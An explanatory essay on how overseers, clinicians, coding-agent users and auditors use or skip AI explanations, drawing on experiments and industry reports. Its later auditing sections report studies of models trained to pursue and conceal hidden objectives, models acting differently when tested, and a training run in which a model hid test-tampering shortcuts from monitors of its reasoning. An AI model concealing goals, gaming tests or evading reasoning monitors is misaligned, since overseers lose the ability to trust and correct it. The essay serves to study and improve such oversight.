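The explanation came in three versions. The vaguest described how a neural network predicts risk. The next added a breakdown of the financial factors behind the high-risk label, and the fullest also included race and gender in the breakdown. Before choosing whether to see the explanation, some participants got a hint that the AI might have used financial factors, and others got a hint that it might have used demographic factors.

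In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. The two percentages come from partly different groups, because the study plan gave only about a quarter of participants a choice about the prediction. Both rates are much higher than the request rates for recommenders, but each participant made a single decision, with the offer clearly visible.

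Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to decline the explanation. In one condition that drew attention to fairness, the gap was about 10 points. In another, Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether the applicant's phone number was odd or even, and the gap almost disappeared.

An explanation that mentions phone numbers takes as long to read as one that mentions race, so effort can't account for the gap. The explanations differed in what they might reveal. An officer who learns that the AI counted an applicant's race against them has to choose between the bonus and treating the applicants fairly, while one who doesn't know can take the AI's advice with an easier conscience. Chan considers the results consistent with wilful ignorance. In terms of the inequality, the explanation had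 a drawback that a shorter text or more prominent link would not have removed.

The explanations did change decisions. Participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two applicants equally when the explanations showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk. Chan's summary also gives this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on whose interests G includes. The applicant in the high-risk group gained, but the lender may have lost money because the AI's recommendation maximised profit. An overseer's employer and an applicant can therefore disagree about whether there was an explanation need.

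Other people disapproved when someone avoided the explanation. In a later part of the experiment, participants could pay one cent to take a dollar from the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision. They took 13.3% of the earnings of people who had accepted a biased recommendation for their own gain. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part. Recording who opened the explanation might therefore put some pressure on overseers to look, although they may open it only for the record and not read it.

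The participants were online and had at most a dollar at stake, and some of those who declined the explanation may have only wanted to finish. A bank's employees have managers, training and the law to consider, so the 45% is weak evidence about real loan officers. The effect of pay is better evidence, because Chan assigned the bonuses at random and the effect disappeared when the explanation could no longer reveal anything embarrassing.

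### Paying less when the explanation is worth more

In the second experiment in *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), Chan left out fairness and planned for 1,000 people to predict whether a past applicant had repaid a loan, with a bonus for accuracy. An AI had labelled the applicant high risk, and participants could buy a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. Chan set the price with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method.

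Each participant named a price twice, before and after receiving a private note about the applicant's two-year employment gap. In the AI's training data, such gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job, but this applicant had spent the time on an accredited training programme.

The note made the explanation more useful. Before it, a participant would predict default whatever the main feature was, so the explanation could only satisfy their curiosity. To use invented numbers, suppose the gap is the main feature in half of cases, and an applicant with such a harmless gap repays 80% of the time when it is the main feature and 20% of the time when something else is. After the note, a participant without the explanation has a 50% chance of being right. A participant with it can predict repayment when the gap is the main feature and default otherwise, and will be right 80% of the time.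 With a $1 bonus for a correct prediction, the explanation is now worth 30 cents.

But the price participants were willing to pay fell by 25.6%, perhaps because they felt they had already learned what they needed from the note. They knew from it that the gap was harmless, but not whether the AI had counted the gap against the applicant. When participants went through both possibilities in a brief tutorial, the price rose by 23.7%.

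Everyone named a price without the note before naming one with it, so fading interest could explain part of the fall. But it wouldn't explain why the price rose with the tutorial. The tutorial may also have suggested that a higher price was the right answer, and using real money reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

This mistake could be more damaging for overseers than for users. Organisations often have a person approve AI decisions because that person has information the system lacks. A loan officer may know that a local factory closed and reopened, and a doctor can see that a patient looks better than the test results suggest. To apply such knowledge, overseers have to know whether the system has already taken it into account or misread it. If they behave like Chan's participants, they will lose interest in the explanation when they have knowledge of their own to combine with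 it.

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 staff members at an HIV clinic in South Carolina a mock-up that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure and the factors behind it. The staff used familiar clinical measurements to make sense of the prediction, but stressed that patients' social circumstances were central to their judgement of risk. They also considered explanations critical for turning predictions into care. They were stating preferences about a static prototype, so the study doesn't show whether they would open an explanation in a busy clinic.

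### What experts open

Experienced professionals do open explanations, at least in experiments. In a 2006 study, 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers, used a working expert system to make a complex judgement. The system offered general explanations while they entered information and others after it gave its recommendation.

The juniors used explanations given during data entry and definitions of concepts more than the experts did, while the experts made more use of explanations that followed the recommendation and of those about procedure. This fits their different jobs, since a junior has to learn what the questions mean, while a partner already knows and wants to see whether the conclusion is sound. It also agrees with Dhaliwal's earlier finding that expertise affects which explanations people choose.

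*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which found that AI explanations may lead people to worse decisions than a recommendation alone. The more explanations the evaluators used, the more closely they followed the recommendation. The explanations may have persuaded them, or evaluators already inclined to agree may have liked reading reasons that supported their view. Following a recommendation more closely helps only when the recommendation is good, so experience in a field doesn't seem to rule out overreliance.

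### Clinicians who check the patient instead

Clinicians sometimes scrutinise an AI's advice without much interest in its reasons. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a hospital that used TREWS. This machine-learning system warns of sepsis, a whole-body reaction that damages organs. Each alert listed the patient's measurements, with the most important ones starred.

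The clinicians had little time to explore features like these, and they didn't think that understanding the system's logic in a particular case would change their decisions. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly assumed that it just checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds. They trusted it because they had watched it work or colleagues had recommended it. One emergency physician did want to know which patients the developers had used to build and test the system, and whether those patients resembled the physician's own. Such an explanation covers the whole system, so a clinician needs to read it only once.

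The clinicians did not simply accept the alerts from TREWS, which produced 31,591 of them over two years at five hospitals. They recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. They could examine the patient, which gave them evidence the model didn't have. The developers had also made checking easier by delaying alerts until there was a sign of organ dysfunction.

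*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a blood-pressure drug for 16 patients described on a computer screen. Doctors who saw an AI's suggested doses changed the amount of fluid by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with doctors who saw no advice. When the suggestion came with a list of the factors that had influenced it, the change was 85 ml, so the explanation added no influence. Doctors spent about 83 seconds on a case with the explanation and 79 without it, a difference small enough to be chance, so they can't have studied the explanation for long.

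Doctors who called the explanations useful followed the explained advice no more closely than the others did. Some doctors commented that the listed factors made little physiological sense, which would be a good reason to ignore them. But because the experiment had no correct doses to compare with, it could not show whether the explanations helped doctors follow good advice and resist bad advice. Such a benefit could leave the average change the same.

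In a follow-up experiment that did include bad advice, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*) had 19 intensive-care doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. The doctors looked more often at the screen showing the AI's recommendation and four explanations when the recommendation was unsafe (962 times on average, compared with 704 when it was safe). Almost all of the increase was in looks at the recommendation itself. Looks at the explanations rose from 75 to 94, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from chance. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong without looking much more at the AI's reasons.

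### An explanation that shows where to look

An explanation may help more if it directs people back to the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. An AI gave them advice, which was wrong for six X-rays. Half of the participants could click "View evidence" to open a card with instructions on which part of the image to check and what to look for. The card didn't include a second diagnosis.

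| When the AI was wrong | Without the card | With the card available |
|---|---|---|
| Switches of gaze between advice and image | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the image | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Accepted the advice with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

Participants with access to the card looked at the image for longer when the advice was wrong. The evidence that they made better decisions is weaker. Each group judged 168 images with wrong advice, so the difference in unchecked acceptance is about 11 judgements. Opening the card counted as a check, so that group had one more way to be classed as checking. The figures also don't capture careful inspection of the image without zooming in or clicking. Even with the card available, participants accepted more than two fifths of the wrong advice.

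The card resembles the highlighted path in the maze experiments because both make the advice easier to check. A star on a TREWS alert is harder to check, because the doctor would have to know how the model weighs that measurement in a patient like this one.

Recent interviews suggest that clinicians want explanations for some decisions and not others. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), most clinicians who discussed AI readings of heart traces did not particularly want to understand how the algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was highly accurate. One wanted "to know less", because clinicians were already overwhelmed. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), which concerned patients with several long-term conditions, 9 of 20 clinicians said they would be more confident if the AI explained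 its recommendation, especially an unfamiliar one. But 16 of the 20 insisted on a simple interface that worked with their existing records.

The two groups were thinking about different tasks. A cardiologist with enough time can look at the heart trace and judge the reading for herself. A general practitioner choosing an antidepressant for a patient who also takes aspirin has to weigh risks that won't appear for weeks, and then explain the choice to the patient. Staff quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) made a similar distinction. One nurse thought a complex explanation was less necessary for assigning a bed than for diagnosing pneumonia.

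A senior nurse in the same study said that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. But the insolvency experts used explanations of the recommendation more than the juniors did. Senior staff may need less teaching but still want grounds for disagreeing. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, cites two studies in which explanations mattered more when the AI's answer might differ from the clinician's own view. Overseers, like film viewers, seem to look for reasons when something surprises them.

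### Approving what a coding agent does

People are asked to approve many more decisions by a coding agent than by a sepsis alarm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to prompt the developer to approve or reject such actions before taking them. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

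Anthropic published these figures while promoting auto mode, which replaces human approval with an automated classifier that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The figures also measure how much people scrutinize actions, not how often they ask for explanations. A developer can reject a command without wondering why the agent proposed it, or ask for the reason and then approve it.

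A high approval rate alone isn't evidence that overseers are inattentive. If 999 of every 1,000 prompts are harmless, a perfect overseer will approve 99.9% of all prompts. Attentive and inattentive overseers differ only in how they respond to the harmful one, so a test of attention has to include harmful prompts.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a coding environment built for the study. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

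The testers had no code of their own to lose, so s was close to zero for them, and they may have been less careful than developers at work. However, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful. The decline during the session looks like habit, but unless Anthropic randomised when the command appeared, some of it could reflect differences between people, since those who reach the fiftieth prompt may be people who click quickly.

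Developers also miss dangerous actions when their own projects are at stake. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to human review.

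### Why people reject plans

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, and can cover dozens of commands. Reading a plan is therefore more useful than reading a single approval prompt, and the user only has to do it once.

Developers also have more to contribute to a plan. In about 400,000 sessions analysed for Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. For example, someone who wants a login page knows whether the plan describes the right one, but may have no opinion about the command that installs a software library.

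The 39% doesn't measure how often people catch errors, because a user may reject a good plan after changing their mind or realizing they forgot to mention something, and asking for another takes little effort. A plan also explains the commands that follow. If the plan includes replacing an old folder, the command that deletes the folder needs no further justification. Some of the people who approve 97% of prompts may have done their checking when they read the plan.

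### Experienced users watch differently

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises above 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which people interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

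Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions could come from users turning off the approval prompts. Without a prompt to reject, they can only stop the agent by interrupting it, so the same objection is counted as an interruption instead of a rejection. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to stay, so they may have supervised differently from the start.

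Overseers most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The common reasons that The Decoder lists do not include wanting to know why Claude was doing something. However, people who supplied context do seem to have understood enough of what Claude was doing to see what it lacked.

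Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have many more steps, and approving each one takes time, which may explain why people check less even when the stakes are higher.

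### What a habit of approving costs

Suppose that one permission prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, though the real rate will vary with the project and the agent. A developer who spends 30 seconds reading each prompt would then read for 8 hours and 20 minutes, on average, for each dangerous one. Few people would keep that up, particularly if the last 600 prompts were all harmless.

Clicking through the prompts also takes time. The table compares four ways of reviewing a set of 1,000 prompts that includes one dangerous prompt. The 17% and 5% come from Anthropic's test, and all the other figures are assumptions.

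| Way of reviewing | Time per 1,000 prompts | Chance of catching the danger | Time per danger caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each prompt for 30 seconds | 8 h 20 min | 90% | 9 h 16 min |
| Click after 2 seconds, early in a session | 33 min | 17% | 3 h 16 min |
| Click after 2 seconds, after 50 prompts | 33 min | 5% | 11 h 7 min |
| Glance for 2 seconds, then spend 5 minutes on each of the 10 oddest | 1 h 23 min | 80% | 1 h 44 min |

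Once clicking quickly has become a habit, it takes more time per danger caught than reading every prompt carefully. It saves time overall only because it misses nearly all the dangers. Selective reading does best, but it depends on dangerous prompts looking odd at a glance. An explanation could help if it pointed out what was unusual, for example that a command would delete files outside the project. A paragraph of reasons on all 1,000 prompts would only make each one take longer to read.

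If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, reading every prompt costs $500 for each dangerous command encountered. If such a command would do $5,000 of damage, the employer is better off having the developer read the prompts, because the employer pays for both the time and the damage. But the developer's manager may notice a late feature and never hear about a deletion that was prevented. In that case, the developer has reason to approve prompts without reading them.

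Many developers no longer see approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have run in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They then have fewer decisions to make, with more at stake in each, so the AI's reasons should be more worth reading.

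### Where overseers differ from users

Overseers weigh the effort of reading an explanation much as users do. They skip the reasons when time is short and look more closely when something surprises them. What they say about an explanation's usefulness does not reliably show whether it influences them. Overseers who can check a decision directly, by examining the patient or running the code, may also have little need for the system's explanation.

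The main difference between users and overseers is that an overseer can gain from not knowing the AI's reasons. Chan's participants had a one-dollar incentive to avoid learning that race had influenced a score, while the film viewer has no reason to avoid learning that a nephew's cartoons influenced a suggestion. A shorter explanation would help an overseer who is short of time, but not one who prefers not to know.

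Overseers may also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. Someone who skips an explanation and picks a dull film knows it within the hour, and can reconsider whether explanations are worth opening. A loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant never sees the repayments that would have followed. The clinicians who used TREWS, however, could watch what happened to their patients and learn when the system was reliable. Without such feedback, an overseer can skip explanations for years without finding out whether any would have mattered.

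## What auditors and regulators need to see

An overseer can approve a loan without reading the explanation, but auditors need evidence to have anything to report. They therefore ask for more than users do, and much of it isn't explanation. They want training data, logs, internal documents, conversations with staff and permission to run their own tests.

### One refusal or three thousand

If the lender approved 60% of applicants from one group and 55% of equally creditworthy applicants from another, an auditor would need about 1,530 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of telling that gap from luck at the usual 5% significance level. Reading the reasons for all 3,060 decisions at two minutes each would take 102 hours. Every reason might be accurate, since each refused applicant could really have had a debt or a short time in the job. The unfairness would lie in how much weight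 the model gives those facts, and the auditor could detect it only by comparing the groups' approval rates.

Explanations of individual decisions become useful once the totals show a gap between groups. If refusals in one group repeatedly cite a short job history, the auditor can resubmit the same applications with a longer one and count how many the model approves. The auditor needs permission to run the model for this test, because refusal letters alone aren't enough.

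### What auditors say they lack

The fullest interview evidence comes from *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). Ojewale, Steed and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools, at 24 organisations including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They also collected 390 audit tools.

Getting data was one of the auditors' most common difficulties. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," one auditor said, adding that companies usually let in only people willing to say nice things. Others reported that companies left out how they had sampled the data, which version of the model it came from, or why they had designed the system as they did. Some companies require auditors to disclose what they are looking for before they can query a system, which gives the company a chance to prepare.

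Public documents often have the same gaps. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says it acquires training data by most of the usual industry methods, then lists the kinds of data it has. Stanford's researchers gave this answer a score of 0 because an auditor can't tell from it which methods Google used.

Even auditors who obtain the data may not understand it. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that 90% of the work is figuring out what the tables and columns are and whether it makes sense to join them. This auditor needed a lot of explanation from the people who built the database.

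Among the 390 tools, Ojewale and colleagues counted 33 for explaining models or exploring their training data, and only 12 that give outsiders controlled access to a company's models and data. Judging by activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, the most popular tool for analysing performance was SHAP, which divides a model's output among the inputs that contributed to it. It is probably popular more because of developers than auditors. Ojewale and colleagues cite research arguing that SHAP's figures are easy to misuse and that explanation methods, which official guidance often recommends, can give people false confidence. About 42% of the explainability tools were proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools, so an auditor may not be able to check how an explanation tool works.

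The interviews don't show that auditors are uninterested in explanations. The researchers asked about tools and obstacles, so explanations came up only if an interviewee raised them. One government auditor did want guidance that covered explainability along with privacy and transparency. The researchers also recruited people through their own networks, mostly in North America.

Auditors want commitments as well as information. In a survey of 152 auditors that Ojewale and colleagues cite, more than 65% reported an unmet need for audited organisations to commit to fixing the problems auditors find within a set time. Better explanations wouldn't meet this need, because the organisation could still ignore the findings.

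### How far querying from outside can go

An auditor who can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs has black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that two other kinds of access allow much more scrutiny. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

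One argument for giving auditors more than query access is that queries reveal only the behaviour they trigger. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who tries 5,000 random prompts has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. If it misbehaves only after a particular phrase, random prompts may never reveal it, while a search of the training data might find the phrase in minutes. An auditor with the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt push the model towards a bad answer. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether an ability that seemed to be missing comes back.

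Black-box access also makes it hard to separate a model from whatever the company has put around it. A filter that blocks dangerous answers can make a dangerous model look harmless. The auditor's report would then be accurate about the product but misleading for anyone who wants to know how the model would behave if the filter failed or someone stole the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires, at a minimum, the ability to query the system. Querying carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any kind of model and, according to the paper, is guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee is too strong for recent models, because research by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research showed that models may behave differently when they detect a test, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed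 six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Some auditors prefer to work without inside access. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that such access "can actually be a trap", because the view from inside is very limited. This journalist analysed outputs because those are what affect people. This approach seems right for investigating who sees which job adverts, but less suitable for auditing a model that behaves well whenever someone might be checking.

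AI companies worry that evaluators with deeper access will take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Safeguards under discussion in October 2026 included having employees observe evaluators as they work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The hardest cases are those in which evaluators need the secret itself as evidence. For example, a description of how a company trained a model may be both valuable to competitors and necessary for judging the model's risks.

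Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as secure interfaces, work on the company's premises and confidentiality agreements. These reduce the risk of leaks but can get in the way of the audit. A company employee who watches an auditor work learns what the auditor suspects, and other staff may speak less freely.

The two papers disagree less than their positions suggest, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit but not sufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* does not settle when an audit requires more than that. One way to find out is to hide something in a model and test which auditors can find it.

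### Looking for a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and not to admit it. For instance, the model had learned that reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth team did not find it and could only query the model.

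The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Asking the model for its reasons would not have been enough, because the researchers had trained it to conceal them.

The result fits Casper's argument, but it is only one comparison. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the team with restricted access had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. The training data also contained documents describing the errors that the model had learned to exploit. If an unwanted goal arose by accident, the training data would probably contain no such documents.

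*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test made up of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that it doesn't reveal when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models using different auditing tools. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

Those tools don't need to look inside the model. For this agent, at least, asking a greater variety of questions was more useful than interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. Human specialists might get more out of them than an agent does. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models were easier to audit if they had learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents rather than demonstrations. Marks and colleagues had used such documents, so their teams may have faced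 one of the easier cases.

The evidence is thin, but it gives auditors a better case for demanding training data and broad rights to run tests than for demanding a view of the model's internal activity. None of the three is an explanation the system could give on request.

### Who may look, and who may publish

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026, in Spanish) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an office, company computers and internal tools "on a par" with those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR in the highest.

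A month later, OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and documentation, and can talk to researchers. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those made public, and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length.

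| Evaluator | What it can see | Who decides what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | The evaluator, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | About as much as Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
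| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Material on agreed claims, models and periods, and approved employees | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |

Evaluators in Anthropic's upper two tiers may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

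Auditors' access to employees and their messages is disputed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This access matters because auditors can request a document only if they suspect it exists, and by reading internal messages they may find problems that nobody outside the company has thought to ask about.

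Anthropic compares its arrangement with outside evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It also admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A bank can't choose its examiners or withhold records from them, whereas Anthropic invited METR and withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

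Inside access has produced a finding that was missing from the public documents. In work separate from the new arrangement, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Explanations of individual outputs could not have revealed this, because the finding concerned the company's progress.

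Anthropic's redactions then prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Like users, readers of the report now have an expert's conclusion and only some of the grounds for it.

An auditor can at least tell readers how much the redacted parts matter. After a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they learn more than they would from unexplained redactions.

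### Reasons that leave out the shortcut

Auditors have limited interest in explanations, but reasoning traces seem to be an exception. OpenAI's agreement gives Apollo the available traces from training runs. Traces can show that a model planned to cheat, which is also why companies read them. But an auditor who relies on a trace needs to know whether training gave the model an incentive to leave things out.

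*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this can happen by accident. In a Google training run, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good grade without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

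According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common.

If those features are a fair measure of shortcuts, the model took about a quarter more shortcuts by the end, or 1,260 for every 1,000 at the start. The number it mentioned fell from 888 to about 801, while the number it didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. An auditor who counted shortcuts from the traces would have seen a fall of about 10%, and one who counted suspicious words would have seen a fall of 61%.

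This was one small run and not part of any model that Google released. But in a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty the likely cause. thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google avoids training its models against the systems that monitor their reasoning. An outside auditor would need training records to confirm this, because a model with nothing to hide may write the same reasoning traces as one that has learned to hide its shortcuts.

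Google could calculate the 36.4% only because it had the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. An auditor can make the same comparison if they can see what an agent did, including which files it changed and which tests it altered. An auditor who had only the reasoning traces couldn't count the shortcuts the model didn't mention. A trace is strong evidence of cheating if the model admits to it there, but only weak evidence of honesty if the model doesn't mention cheating.

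Reasoning traces are probably more dependable on hard problems. Thezvi interprets Google's results as showing that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to do so, but performs worse on hard tasks as a result. A model can't easily leave reasoning out of its trace if it has to write that reasoning down to solve the problem. How far an auditor can trust a trace therefore depends on the task. Traces are now under audit themselves, since one of the four claims Apollo is assessing at OpenAI is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

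The reasons given for simpler systems' decisions call for the same caution, although they are easier to test. Suppose a lender's letter attributes a refusal to the applicant's short job history. If an auditor lengthens that history and the system still refuses the loan, however long the history is, then changing the stated reason would not have changed the decision.

### How much of the demand comes with the job

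What an auditor needs depends heavily on the assignment. Some audits require many explanations from the company, while others mainly require permission to attack its systems. To review Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about specific parts of it. For another assignment, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications.

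Regulators and prosecutors need evidence for what they have to prove. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control" and of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. To argue that a company has such a culture, they need records of incidents and of what managers knew. A model's account of an incident may help to reconstruct it, but it can't show why the company released the model.

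Overseers spend their own time on explanations, whereas much of the burden of an audit falls on the audited company, which has to find the documents, free up its staff and risk its secrets. Auditors therefore lose little by requesting material that is unlikely to be useful. But an auditor who depends on the company's invitation may ask for too little in order to be invited back. Boston 25 News reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access and free use of their models. Auditors' requests are thus no better a measure of need than users' clicks, although the errors have different causes.

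No study named here counts what auditors request, what they receive and what changes their conclusions. Ojewale and colleagues did their research before AI companies began placing evaluators in their offices, and only about ten of their 35 interviewees worked for government agencies. With little extra work, an audit team could record which document, test or conversation led to each finding, and whether the team could have reached it from outside the company.

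An experiment could also measure the value of each kind of access separately. Researchers could randomly assign human teams to audit models like those in AuditBench with queries only, with queries and training data, or with a model's reasoning traces. If teams found the hidden behaviour in 40% of audits with queries alone and 70% with training data as well, about 40 audits with each kind of access would usually be enough to detect the difference, compared with the four teams in total that Marks and colleagues had.

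## Deciding which explanations to provide and how

A lender that gives its auditors every record they ask for may still not know what to show its loan officers. A designer can handle explanations in five ways, whether the user is a loan officer with a few minutes for each application or a music listener with a few seconds for each song.

| Delivery | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
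|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | It takes nobody's time | Nobody can correct an error that a reason would have exposed | Complaints turn up errors that one line would have revealed |
| On request | Only people who want it spend time on it | People who need it don't ask | Wrong outputs that nobody queried |
| Short and automatic | It reaches people who would never ask | People ignore it, or it persuades them | People accept wrong outputs as often as before, or more often |
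| Triggered by a sign of trouble | It directs attention to the riskiest cases | Some trouble gives no sign | Errors pile up among the unflagged cases |
| Required engagement before deciding | The overseer forms a view of their own | It becomes a ritual | Identical written reasons and instant first answers |

A refused applicant should get short reasons automatically, because she may not know there is anything to dispute. Auditors need records and permission to run tests, which none of the five provides.

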